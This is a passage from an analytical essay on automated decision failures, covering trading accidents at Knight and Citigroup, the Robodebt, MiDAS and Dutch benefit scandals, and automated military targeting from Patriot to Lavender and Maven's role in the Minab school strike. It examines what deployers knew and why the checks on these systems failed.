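| Stopped before trading began | $255 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
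| Suspended by automatic controls during trading | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm's design also limited the damage, because it spread each order over the day instead of sending it all at once. In about 14 minutes, Citigroup still sold 24 times as much as the trader had intended, and lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4 per cent. The FCA says only that the fall coincided with the sale. An investment manager quoted in Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* put more of the blame on other firms' algorithms, which had reacted to the sale. Nasdaq, which runs the Stockholm exchange, saw no reason to cancel any trades, according to City AM's *Citi trader error sparks flash crash in European markets*.

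The teams monitoring for such errors did not stop this one. The usual team was on leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about large orders and escalated none of them, while its staff phoned around the firm and read newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team, whose software filtered out nearly all of its alerts, emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had noticed the mistake and cancelled the order.

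A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, and the London desk got one eleven days after the accident.

### The four questions

| | Knight, 2012 | Selling program, 2010 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the machine do what its developers built it to do? | No. Abandoned code ran without its counter | Yes | The algorithm did, but missing data defeated a check on the order |
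| What did the deployer believe? | Its chief executive believed that its controls met the rules | Unclear | Managers knew that trading controls were weak |
| What evidence was available beforehand? | A smaller accident ten months earlier. Checking the servers would have revealed the mistake | The program had no price limit, and the market was already falling | Audits, regulators' letters, earlier accidents and the New York limit |
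| What could nobody undo? | Nearly all of the $461 million loss | Losses on trades that the exchanges let stand | The $48 million loss |

On this evidence, Knight's launch was premature, and so was Citigroup's decision to let its London algorithm accept a basket of any size. Both firms could have found or fixed the weakness with little effort. The 2010 case is less clear, because the investor would have had to foresee how other firms' programs would respond.

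These programs all followed fixed rules. If a firm lets an AI model choose its trades, the orders will be harder to predict and the model harder to test. But a cap on outgoing orders doesn't depend on what produced them, so this control, which Knight and Citigroup lacked, would be at least as useful for AI trading.

### What the managers believed

Official investigations are very good at establishing what a system did. They are much weaker on why managers allowed it to.

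The best evidence of misplaced confidence at Knight comes from a compliance certificate. Under the SEC's market access rule, a broker's chief executive must certify each year that its risk controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this wording was a drafting error, and that the chief executive and eight senior employees believed the firm was following the rule. They were wrong, but misplaced confidence in compliance is different from estimating the chance of a runaway router and getting it too low.

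Nobody at Knight seems to have made such an estimate. Its reviewers listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 a trading desk had mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether others could also send mistaken orders. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under the market access rule, one of its officials blamed the disaster on Knight's failure to ask such questions.

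None of the usual explanations easily fits this. Knight had strong reason to care about a loss that could destroy it, so it wasn't indifferent. It acted as if it were certain its router would work, whether or not anyone there consciously believed that. Pressure to be ready for the NYSE's launch may also have played a part, but the SEC didn't examine that. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the account of its managers' beliefs.

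Overconfidence explains less of what went wrong at Citigroup, where managers had repeatedly heard about problems with the firm's controls. In August 2020 the firm's auditors reported that nobody was monitoring how traders overrode soft warnings, including in the order system involved in the 2022 accident. They warned that mistaken orders could "potentially cause market disruption". The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised the firm's controls in 2019, 2020 and 2021. In another system, traders changed a limit on order size about 985 times in just over a year without getting approval, which they didn't know they needed.

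Citigroup had an accident much like Knight's in 2021. Its engineers switched off a check they considered redundant, and a software bug switched off several others with it. One client's order then turned into more than a million orders, at about 600 a second. Staff stopped it 18 minutes after the exchange had noticed the problem.

Citigroup was working on its controls throughout, and the regulator acknowledged considerable progress. A 2021 review had listed 59 improvements to make. The firm knew that its controls were weak and kept trading while it repaired them. That could have been a reasonable risk or a way of putting profit ahead of safety. The regulators' notices don't include the internal discussions that would show which. Cost is a poor explanation for the missing basket limit, because the firm quickly added one afterwards. Perhaps nobody had realised that this gap was more urgent than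 the others.

### The firms that had no accident

Regulators usually investigate in this depth only after something has gone wrong, which makes it hard to tell how dangerous any given weakness is. Suppose that over ten years, one firm without a cap on its orders has a disaster. The official report would read the same whether four firms or 40 had no cap during that time, but the rate would be one disaster per 40 years of uncapped trading by a firm in the first case and one per 400 years in the second.

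Accident reports also count a warning only on the occasion when it mattered. After an earlier mistake in 2020, a Citigroup trader said the pop-up warning appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. A warning that is usually harmless is easy to click through.

Citigroup's weaknesses were probably not unusual. In August 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority wrote to the firms it regulates about trading-control problems it had seen across the market and the industry's lack of progress in fixing them. It told each firm to assess itself against the 11 issues raised and reply by the end of March 2021. Citigroup admitted to weaknesses on all 11. The Prudential Regulation Authority does not describe the other firms' replies, which would give a much better idea of how many had the same weaknesses but no accident.

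## Public inquiries into automated benefit decisions

Knight Capital bore most of the losses from its own mistake, but a wrong benefit decision mostly harms the claimant. There is also better evidence about motives in benefit scandals than in trading accidents, because some of the inquiries could compel officials to testify and hand over their emails.

### Robodebt and the averaging error

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The Robodebt Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents. In its report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the commission concluded that the scheme's method was neither accurate nor lawful. An official summary of the findings, released by the Department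 of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, covers who knew what and when.

Australian law set most working-age benefits each fortnight according to the claimant's earnings in that fortnight, but the tax office had only annual earnings. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the program spread a person's annual earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. It treated any excess as undeclared income unless the person proved otherwise.

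A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefit for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings while on benefit. The program spreads her annual earnings of A$26,000 evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. This assigns A$13,000 to the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing. If her benefit should fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified version of the real rules), she appears to owe A$450 for each benefit fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, even though she was paid the correct amount.

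Averaging also makes her earnings look too low during the months when she worked. That doesn't help her, because she wasn't claiming anything then.

Very few claimants had the steady income that the method assumed. An expert who wrote a report for the Royal Commission found that, among claimants with earnings, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments and around 5 per cent of those on Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, had stable incomes over a full year, according to the expert's article in The Conversation. Of those whose income varied, more than 80 per cent had fortnights when it was at least A$200 above or below their average.

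The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits and designed the scheme, could have known this from its own work. In 2014 its staff compared debts calculated by averaging with debts calculated by hand, and just over 95 per cent differed. Some of the differences may have been small, but the department had good reason to measure them before sending out debt notices in bulk.

### Who had to prove what

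For years before Robodebt, officials had occasionally used averaging, usually with the claimant's agreement and alongside other evidence that their pay was regular. Robodebt made it the default for anyone who didn't answer a letter. The scheme covered income as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so a person who heard from the department in late 2016 might need payslips more than five years old. The department had legal powers to get pay records itself, but left this to claimants.

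The Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia’s Robodebt scheme* attributes this reversal of the burden of proof to automating the whole process, from matching the records to collecting repayments online. Joel Townsend, director of Monash University's law clinics, told the lawyers' magazine LSJ that many disadvantaged people would inevitably be unable to disprove the government's claim.

The problem had already appeared in a small pilot in May and June 2015, when the department tested a manual version on 2,600 people. About 60 per cent did not respond to its attempts to contact them, a much higher share than the budget had assumed. At that rate, a rule that treats silence as proof would decide most cases. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, but a manager stopped it from going to her. The Royal Commission thought that either she had heard the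 results orally or her staff were afraid to bring her bad news.

The online system went live in July 2016, and by Christmas the department was sending more than 20,000 letters a week. It defended their accuracy by saying that about 80 per cent of those sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the remaining 20 per cent the error rate. The true rate could have been far higher, because the 80 per cent included debts calculated by averaging, the method whose accuracy was in question.

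The government claimed a total of A$1.73 billion from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. In *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Shorten, then the minister in charge of government services, cited 433,000 people identified in the Federal Court. At the same press conference, the prime minister gave a total of 526,000 people and A$1.76 billion. The counts probably cover different sets of debts.

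The government had budgeted for the scheme to save A$4.77 billion by 2021–22, but the Royal Commission estimated that it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run, suspend and unwind. It lost money partly because the website meant to replace staff worked so poorly that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary workers to answer enquiries.

### The warnings

The deployer in this case received an unusual number of warnings, several of them in writing and from its own lawyers.

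| Date | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit law, advised that averaged debts might not comply with it | Social Services objected to the plan, and Human Services removed the word "averaging" from its proposal |
| January 2017 | The acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice amid heavy public criticism | Campbell told staff to stop working on the request, the Royal Commission found |
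| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt | Human Services did not appeal, and went on averaging in other cases |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm sent Social Services draft advice on whether averaging was lawful | Social Services paid the bill but never had the advice finalised |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that the method did not comply with the law | The government stopped raising debts solely by averaging in November |

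The tribunal's ruling might have ended the scheme two and a half years earlier. But the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so other claimants and their lawyers couldn't cite it. Human Services also did not appeal, and so avoided a hearing that might have made the issue public.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, opened an inquiry into the scheme in January 2017. Officials at Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then supplied it while falsely claiming that Human Services had changed the plan to deal with the objections. The head of Social Services assured the Ombudsman that the scheme was lawful, but he had not checked and did not know that his own department held advice to the contrary. The Ombudsman relied heavily on this unverified assurance, and ministers and officials then cited the Ombudsman's report as independent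 proof that the scheme was sound.

### What the officials knew

Some people involved in Robodebt seem to have been honestly mistaken, at least at first. The two middle-ranking officials who developed the idea in 2014 were not lawyers. They misread a section of the benefits law as permission to average income, and thought the practice must be acceptable because the department had "always" used it. The Royal Commission found no evidence that they knew at the time that the plan was unlawful. They later helped remove references to averaging from the proposal. The Commission could not conclude that they meant to mislead the Cabinet by doing so, although it found that both had seen the objections from Social Services by then.

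The senior officials are harder to excuse than their staff. The proposal sent to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 stated that how officials assessed income and calculated overpayments would not change. The Royal Commission found that Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible, had set out to mislead the Cabinet. Campbell described her failure to correct the proposal as an oversight, but the Commission concluded that she knew it was misleading and chose to stay silent.

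Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, was the minister who took the proposal to the Cabinet. He had signed an earlier document stating that the plan needed a change in the law, but the version he presented stated that it didn't. The Royal Commission found that he should have asked why this had changed. It also rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice.

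Budget pressure favoured the proposal, because officials knew ministers wanted savings from benefits and it promised large ones. In her preface, Holmes remarked on "how little interest there seems to have been" in whether the scheme was legal, and described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide that it wasn't. Her remarks are quoted in *Robodebt Royal Commission*, a briefing note by APRA, a financial regulator.

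Much of this behaviour falls somewhere between indifference and knowing illegality. Officials avoided asking people who might give an unwelcome answer, left legal advice in draft, and allowed unwelcome reports to go unfinished. PricewaterhouseCoopers, a consultancy, had nearly finished a critical report on the scheme in 2017 when, according to the Royal Commission, Campbell decided that the department should not receive it. Someone who tries this hard to avoid learning of problems is not overconfident in the ordinary sense. In the models discussed earlier, a trustworthy test stops an overconfident deployer, but Robodebt's deployer continued despite having the results of several such tests.

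Officials had some reason to think the scheme was lawful. Averaging had long been used, some tribunal members did not adopt the reasoning of the March 2017 ruling, and officials who joined later inherited a scheme that the Ombudsman appeared to have approved. Renée Leon, who took over Human Services from Campbell, asked her chief lawyer in 2018 about a critical ruling: "Did we make an error?" The lawyer said they had not, and the Royal Commission thought it reasonable for her to rely on that answer at the time. But the Commission thought that by March 2019, when she told the Ombudsman that the legal position was "not uncertain", she had enough information to know that this was wrong.

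The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Canberra Daily reported that the anti-corruption commission attributed Morrison's failure to recognise misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments.

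Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result of the findings, which rest on the balance of probabilities. The commission judged that the admissible evidence could not prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Compulsory questioning produced good evidence of what officials knew, including key admissions, but prosecutors cannot use those admissions.

The two inquiries conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. The anti-corruption commission applied a legal definition of corruption to a few specific events, and an official can fail badly in a public duty without meeting that definition. On either account, honest overconfidence in the program explains only part of what happened, mostly the part before 2015.

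### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to manage unemployment benefits. MiDAS went beyond Robodebt's allegations of overpayment by issuing findings that people had committed fraud.

When MiDAS found a discrepancy between a claimant's records and an employer's, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using after finding work. Anyone who didn't reply within ten days could receive a fraud finding that no person had reviewed. The penalty was four times the disputed amount on top of repayment, so a disputed $1,000 became a demand for $5,000, plus interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. MiDAS also sometimes spread an employer's quarterly pay figures evenly over the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt did with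 annual figures.

The state's unemployment agency stopped issuing fully automatic fraud findings in 2015, after claimants sued and the federal government raised concerns. It then re-examined about 22,000 of them and found that 93 per cent were wrong. A wider review of about 40,000 automatic findings put the error rate at 85 per cent. In about 22,600 other cases, where staff had played some part, 44 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong.

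Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the difference between the last two figures does not necessarily show the benefit of human approval. Even if staff involvement did halve the error rate, 44 per cent would still be an unacceptable error rate for a fraud investigator.

In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process, which includes a fair chance to respond before the state takes their property. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year, having already refunded a similar sum.

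No inquiry has revealed the thinking of Michigan's officials as thoroughly as the Royal Commission did for Australia's. The agency cut its staff heavily around the time it launched MiDAS, and money from penalties flowed into its own funds. The error rate was so high that a reviewer checking a random sample of 20 findings would almost certainly have noticed it, and the check would have taken perhaps a few days. Indifference, encouraged by the savings and the penalty money, therefore seems a likelier explanation than a real belief that MiDAS was accurate, but without the internal records this remains an inference.

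### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and settles the account later. From 2013 it gave applications a risk score, using a model trained on past cases. One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) found that they received no explanation of the scores. Reviewers therefore had to look for a reason themselves.

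The recovery rule, however, was what ruined families. For example, if parents received €12,000 for a year's childcare but could not prove that they had paid €500 of their own share, the tax administration reclaimed the full €12,000 rather than reducing the benefit in proportion. If it also classed the parents as grossly negligent or deliberately dishonest, it refused them an affordable repayment plan. Many victims owed tens of thousands of euros, and some parents lost their homes or jobs.

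The model played a smaller part in this than it may seem. Many of the families came under suspicion because investigators targeted a whole childcare agency, and people rather than software applied the all-or-nothing rule. A fairer model would have spread the investigations more evenly, but a missing receipt would have been just as ruinous for the families investigated.

Dutch officials had some reason to think they were following the law, since the highest administrative court upheld the recovery rule until October 2019. But in 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, advised that it had acted unlawfully towards a group of parents and should compensate them. The National Ombudsman also recommended compensation that year. Senior officials did not act on Palmen's memo, and parliament did not see it until 2020. That December a parliamentary committee found that the authorities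 had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned a month later.

Whether officials can claim ignorance depends on their role and when they acted. A caseworker in 2014 could sincerely believe that the rule was lawful and still be indifferent to what it did to people. The senior officials who had Palmen's memo in 2017 can't claim ignorance. A second parliamentary inquiry, which questioned witnesses under oath, called its 2024 report *Blind to People and the Law*.

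### Britain's child benefit suspensions

Child benefit in Britain normally stops if a family is abroad for more than eight weeks. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, compared child benefit claims with Home Office international travel records to find parents who had emigrated without saying so.

HMRC first ran a pilot in which it checked a parent's tax and employment records before suspending payment. The pilot stopped about 2,600 claims and, by the government's estimate, saved £17 million. The check takes little work and is sensible, because someone still on a British employer's payroll has probably not emigrated. When HMRC expanded the scheme in 2025, it dropped the check to speed up the process.

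It then suspended payments to about 23,500 families. Some had gone on holiday and come home by a route that left no record. Families in Northern Ireland who flew out of Belfast and returned through Dublin, for example, crossed a land border with no passport control. Others had booked flights and never taken them. Most of the families turned out to be still eligible, as expected from the earlier arithmetic on base rates, since few claimants emigrate and many take holidays.

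HMRC apologised after journalists exposed the errors in October 2025, restored the employment check and promised to give parents a month to respond before suspending payment.

There is no sign that HMRC knowingly broke the law. Overconfidence fits better here than in the other cases. HMRC had piloted travel data combined with employment records, then deployed travel data alone and expected similar results. Whoever designed the pilot at HMRC had evidently seen why the employment check mattered. HMRC had started small, as deployers are often told to do, but the handover was still premature given the evidence it already had.

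### New Zealand's wrongly suspended payments

New Zealand's problems with benefit reviews in 2026 are a useful test of how much to blame on automation. A 2025 law, which took effect in March 2026, required the Ministry of Social Development to review certain benefits at least once every 52 weeks. According to the bill's explanatory note, automated decision-making would handle parts of the reviews. News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut but the ministry says some* (2026) describes two separate failures that followed.

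The first problem came from how the law was drafted. Its list of payments that a review could not suspend left out the Winter Energy Payment, which helps people heat their homes, so that payment could stop when the ministry reviewed someone's other entitlements. This affected 14,862 pensioners and veterans between 1 May and 7 August. A clerk working from the same list could have made the same mistake, but automation may have spread it faster and removed the chance that a clerk would ask whether the payment was meant to stop.

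The second failure was a backlog. So many people returned their review forms at once that there weren't enough staff to process them all before the deadlines, and some payments stopped even though the claimants had done everything asked of them. The design of the process also contributed, because a missed deadline triggered a suspension instead of a reminder to the ministry. As with the veto rule described at the start, an unread form counted against the claimant.

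Parliament had little time to catch either problem. The bill passed its first and second readings on 22 May 2025, the day it was introduced, and became law five weeks later. A review in September 2026 found payment errors of NZ$2.5 million, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m*.

In August 2026, a member of parliament asked the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, whether he was confident that automated decisions and mandatory reviews had not led to wrongful cancellations of main benefits. He answered "Yes". Louise Upston, the minister in charge, also denied that the reviews had wrongly cut any main benefits, but conceded under further questioning that delays had "possibly" done so. Days later the ministry confirmed that it had wrongly suspended payments, but said it could not tell how many because the information was scattered across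 individual files. Luxon therefore had no figures to justify his confidence. The ministers' assurances were overconfident, but the choices made before the launch may have had more to do with haste.

### What repayment did not undo

Governments eventually returned most of the money in these cases. In Australia the government cancelled the debts and, as LSJ reports, refunded more than A$720 million. A first class-action settlement added A$112 million, mostly for lost interest. This was divided among so many people that 54 per cent of recipients got less than A$300 and one in four less than A$50, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

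The Royal Commission's evidence reopened the matter, and in June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, the largest from a class action in Australian history (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each. In September, AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that payment was due before the end of 2026. Parliament passed the bill protecting the payments that month (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The litigation's funder has appealed over its own share (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

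Someone who paid a false debt in 2016 will have waited about four years for a refund and ten for most of the compensation. In the meantime, people went without food or borrowed to pay the government money they did not owe. Many told the Royal Commission that being accused had done them lasting harm because it made them feel like criminals. Claimants in Michigan had the same experience and were also formally found to have committed fraud. Some went bankrupt before the state admitted its mistake.

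Even a short interruption can do damage that back pay doesn't repair. New Zealand's ministry says it has resumed and backdated the payments caught in the backlog, but money for June's heating does little good if it arrives in August. British parents also received their arrears, but some had to find money for food or childcare elsewhere for weeks beforehand.

Dutch families have waited longest for a settlement of their losses. The government promised each recognised victim at least €30,000 and had recognised roughly 40,000 parents by 2025, which implies a minimum of €1.2 billion. Many families were still waiting for an assessment of their full losses. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 1,600 children of affected parents whom the authorities had placed in care. Its comparison with similar families did not show that the scandal had raised the rate, so these separations cannot all be attributed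 to the debts, but compensation cannot undo any to which the debts did contribute.

Robodebt also contributed to deaths. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts, and it knew of a third death that appeared to have resulted from one of the scheme's letters. The commission was confident that there were others. Nobody has a reliable count, and one would be hard to produce because suicide rarely has a single cause. By July 2017, the minister responsible knew that two families had named the scheme as a factor in a relative's death. He did not order a review of its basic design, and the scheme ran for more than two more years.

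In the petition *Demand justice and fair compensation for Robodebt victims*, one of the mothers describes what happened after her son died. The government waived his debt in June 2019, after she reported his death. She says it later used the waiver as a reason to exclude her from the class action.

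## Investigations of automated and AI-assisted targeting

Officials had months or years to stop Robodebt before the deaths that followed it, but a mistaken missile strike leaves no such time to intervene. The causes of a mistaken strike are also harder to establish, because armed forces usually investigate themselves and can keep the results secret.

### Patriot batteries in the Iraq War

Patriot is an American air defence system made up of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its software tracks each object in the sky and classifies it as an aircraft or a type of missile from its speed, height and path. In semi-automatic mode, a crew member must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything it has classified as a missile threat unless someone stops it.

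The US Army had a good reason to want an automatic mode, because several ballistic missiles may arrive within minutes of each other and missing one can be disastrous. In February 1991, a software timing error prevented a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia from tracking an Iraqi missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. A British board of inquiry reported the following year that the battery's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The software's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, although the battery's crew only needed protection from the kinds that Iraq might have. The aircraft did not answer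 the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a fault on board. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which made it harder for its crew to check with anyone else.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when it changed course.

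On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The operators' screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

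The launch against the Hornet had no human approval. A person did approve the launch against the Tornado, but this made no difference to the outcome because the people who fired relied on the same wrong classification that the software would have acted on by itself.

In a 2005 report, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot system a success against missiles because it had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same skies, giving Patriot units millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. Two fatal errors in a million observations would be an excellent rate by most standards, but real missiles were so rare that two of the system's 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, killed allies. The same problem arises when a fraud detector screens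 mostly honest claimants.

The task force concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for the war it was used in. It also noted that the equipment for telling friend from foe had performed badly in many earlier exercises, so the Army had evidence of this weakness before the invasion.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, helped the Army work out what had gone wrong. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he traces the shootings to decisions made long before 2003. The Army had automated as much as it could without considering what work this left for the crew, who had to watch the system for hours without needing to intervene and then correct it within seconds. It also assumed that operators of a more automated system needed less expertise. Training relied on rote drills and gave crews little practice at recognising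 a misclassified object. Earlier tests had exposed the classification errors, but the Army had neither fixed them properly nor prepared its crews for them.

Overconfidence describes the crews well, because their instructors had taught them to trust the software. The officials who had seen the test results may not have shared this trust. The known fault may have been left out of the training course through neglect, or because people believed somebody else was dealing with it.

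### Lavender

Patriot's operators faced an object that seemed about to kill them. Israel's military had more time to decide how to use Lavender, a system for finding people to attack in Gaza.

In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, described Lavender in an article by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the system learned the characteristics of known militants, such as belonging to a messaging group with another militant or changing phones often, and then scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. They said that at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

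The officers said the army approved the use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent correct. If that rate held for the whole list, 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was male. Two of them said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and in some cases more than 100 for a senior commander. Another program alerted the army when a target entered his family's home.

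The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its analysts had to examine every target independently.

Days after the article appeared, The Guardian reported on a 2023 lecture by a colonel who headed the AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. He described a machine-learning tool that started from known militants and looked for people like them, and said the military had used it in Gaza in 2021. His account is hard to reconcile with the denial, but it doesn't establish how officers used Lavender two years later.

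The limits on civilian deaths are better documented. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order of 7 October 2023 had authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The newspaper had seen military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after Hamas's attack that day, but maintained that its conduct was lawful.

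If the officers' account is right, the army seems to have known roughly how often Lavender was wrong and decided that this was acceptable, so overconfidence explains little of what happened. The army had measured what matters here, the share of flags that were correct, which Michigan's unemployment agency never measured for its own system. The army's sample of several hundred was large enough to estimate the error rate to within three or four percentage points.

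The officers said that the army changed the Lavender score at which a person counted as a militant, and an error rate measured at one cut-off doesn't apply at a lower one. But people chose the limit of 15 or 20 civilians, and they could have chosen the same limit for a list compiled by clerks. Lavender increased how often that limit applied. Nobody outside the military knows how many strikes followed from Lavender's scores, so its share of the deaths in Gaza remains unknown.

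### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, has a wider range of functions than Lavender reportedly had. It grew out of Project Maven, which the US military began in 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) calls Project Maven arguably the military's most significant AI project.

The original problem was that drones in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded far more video than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes an estimate by an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery.

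Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, which officers can use to plan a strike. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system identifies which unit is best placed to attack a target and proposes routes and munitions. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reported that while the United States was planning its attack on Iran, Maven also suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

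Maven includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) describes Claude's task as scanning and summarising documents. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) says some early reports were wrong to give Claude a leading role in choosing targets.

Formally, Maven only advises. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the war, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. The deployer decides whether officers spend any of the time saved checking the results.

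### The strike on Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Teachers had just learned that the war had begun and were calling parents to collect their children. A doctor quoted by Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, said that staff moved some pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit there.

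Published counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Iranian state media reported the highest figure, 168 children and 14 adults. In April the local prosecutor reduced the official total to 156, counting 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Airwars has since identified 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. The lower figures are more reliable because they are based on names and, for some of the victims, DNA tests.

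The intended target was a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy next to the school. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had worked out the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data that labelled the school building as a military target. The missiles appear to have hit the building that the officers had selected.

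### How an old record survived

The building had once been part of the base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Workers removed the nearby watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. In *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Erfan (2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting that the site was recognisable from above as a school by 2018.

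The US military keeps its list of possible targets in a database run by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Each site has a number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, pointed out longstanding problems in 2020. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that in the mid-2010s some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

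One analyst noticed the change at Minab and recorded it in 2019, but the digital intelligence tool the analyst used wasn't connected to the target database, and the information never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the site several times without correcting its entry.

The Decoder credits the story of the analyst's note to the Los Angeles Times, while Erfan credits it to Bloomberg. Both may refer to the same reporting, since the DIA's response in The Decoder's version was a reply to Bloomberg. The story has some separate support from a source who told CNN that another surveillance tool had picked up the changes and that the findings had never reached the database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

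The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the separate entrances and playground already existed, so the age of the imagery may not have been the main problem. Someone looking for a school could have found one in the imagery, but an analyst checking whether the buildings on a known base were still standing might not have noticed it.

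The agencies also had little reason to look closely, because Iran's navy had traditionally ranked below its missiles among the DIA's priorities. The site was such a low priority that nobody updated its entry, yet it was still considered important enough to attack on the first day.

### The warnings to check again

In July CNN reported that both databases, MIDB and MARS, had warned users to update information about Iranian targets before acting on it, and that senior commanders had bypassed the warnings. Two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

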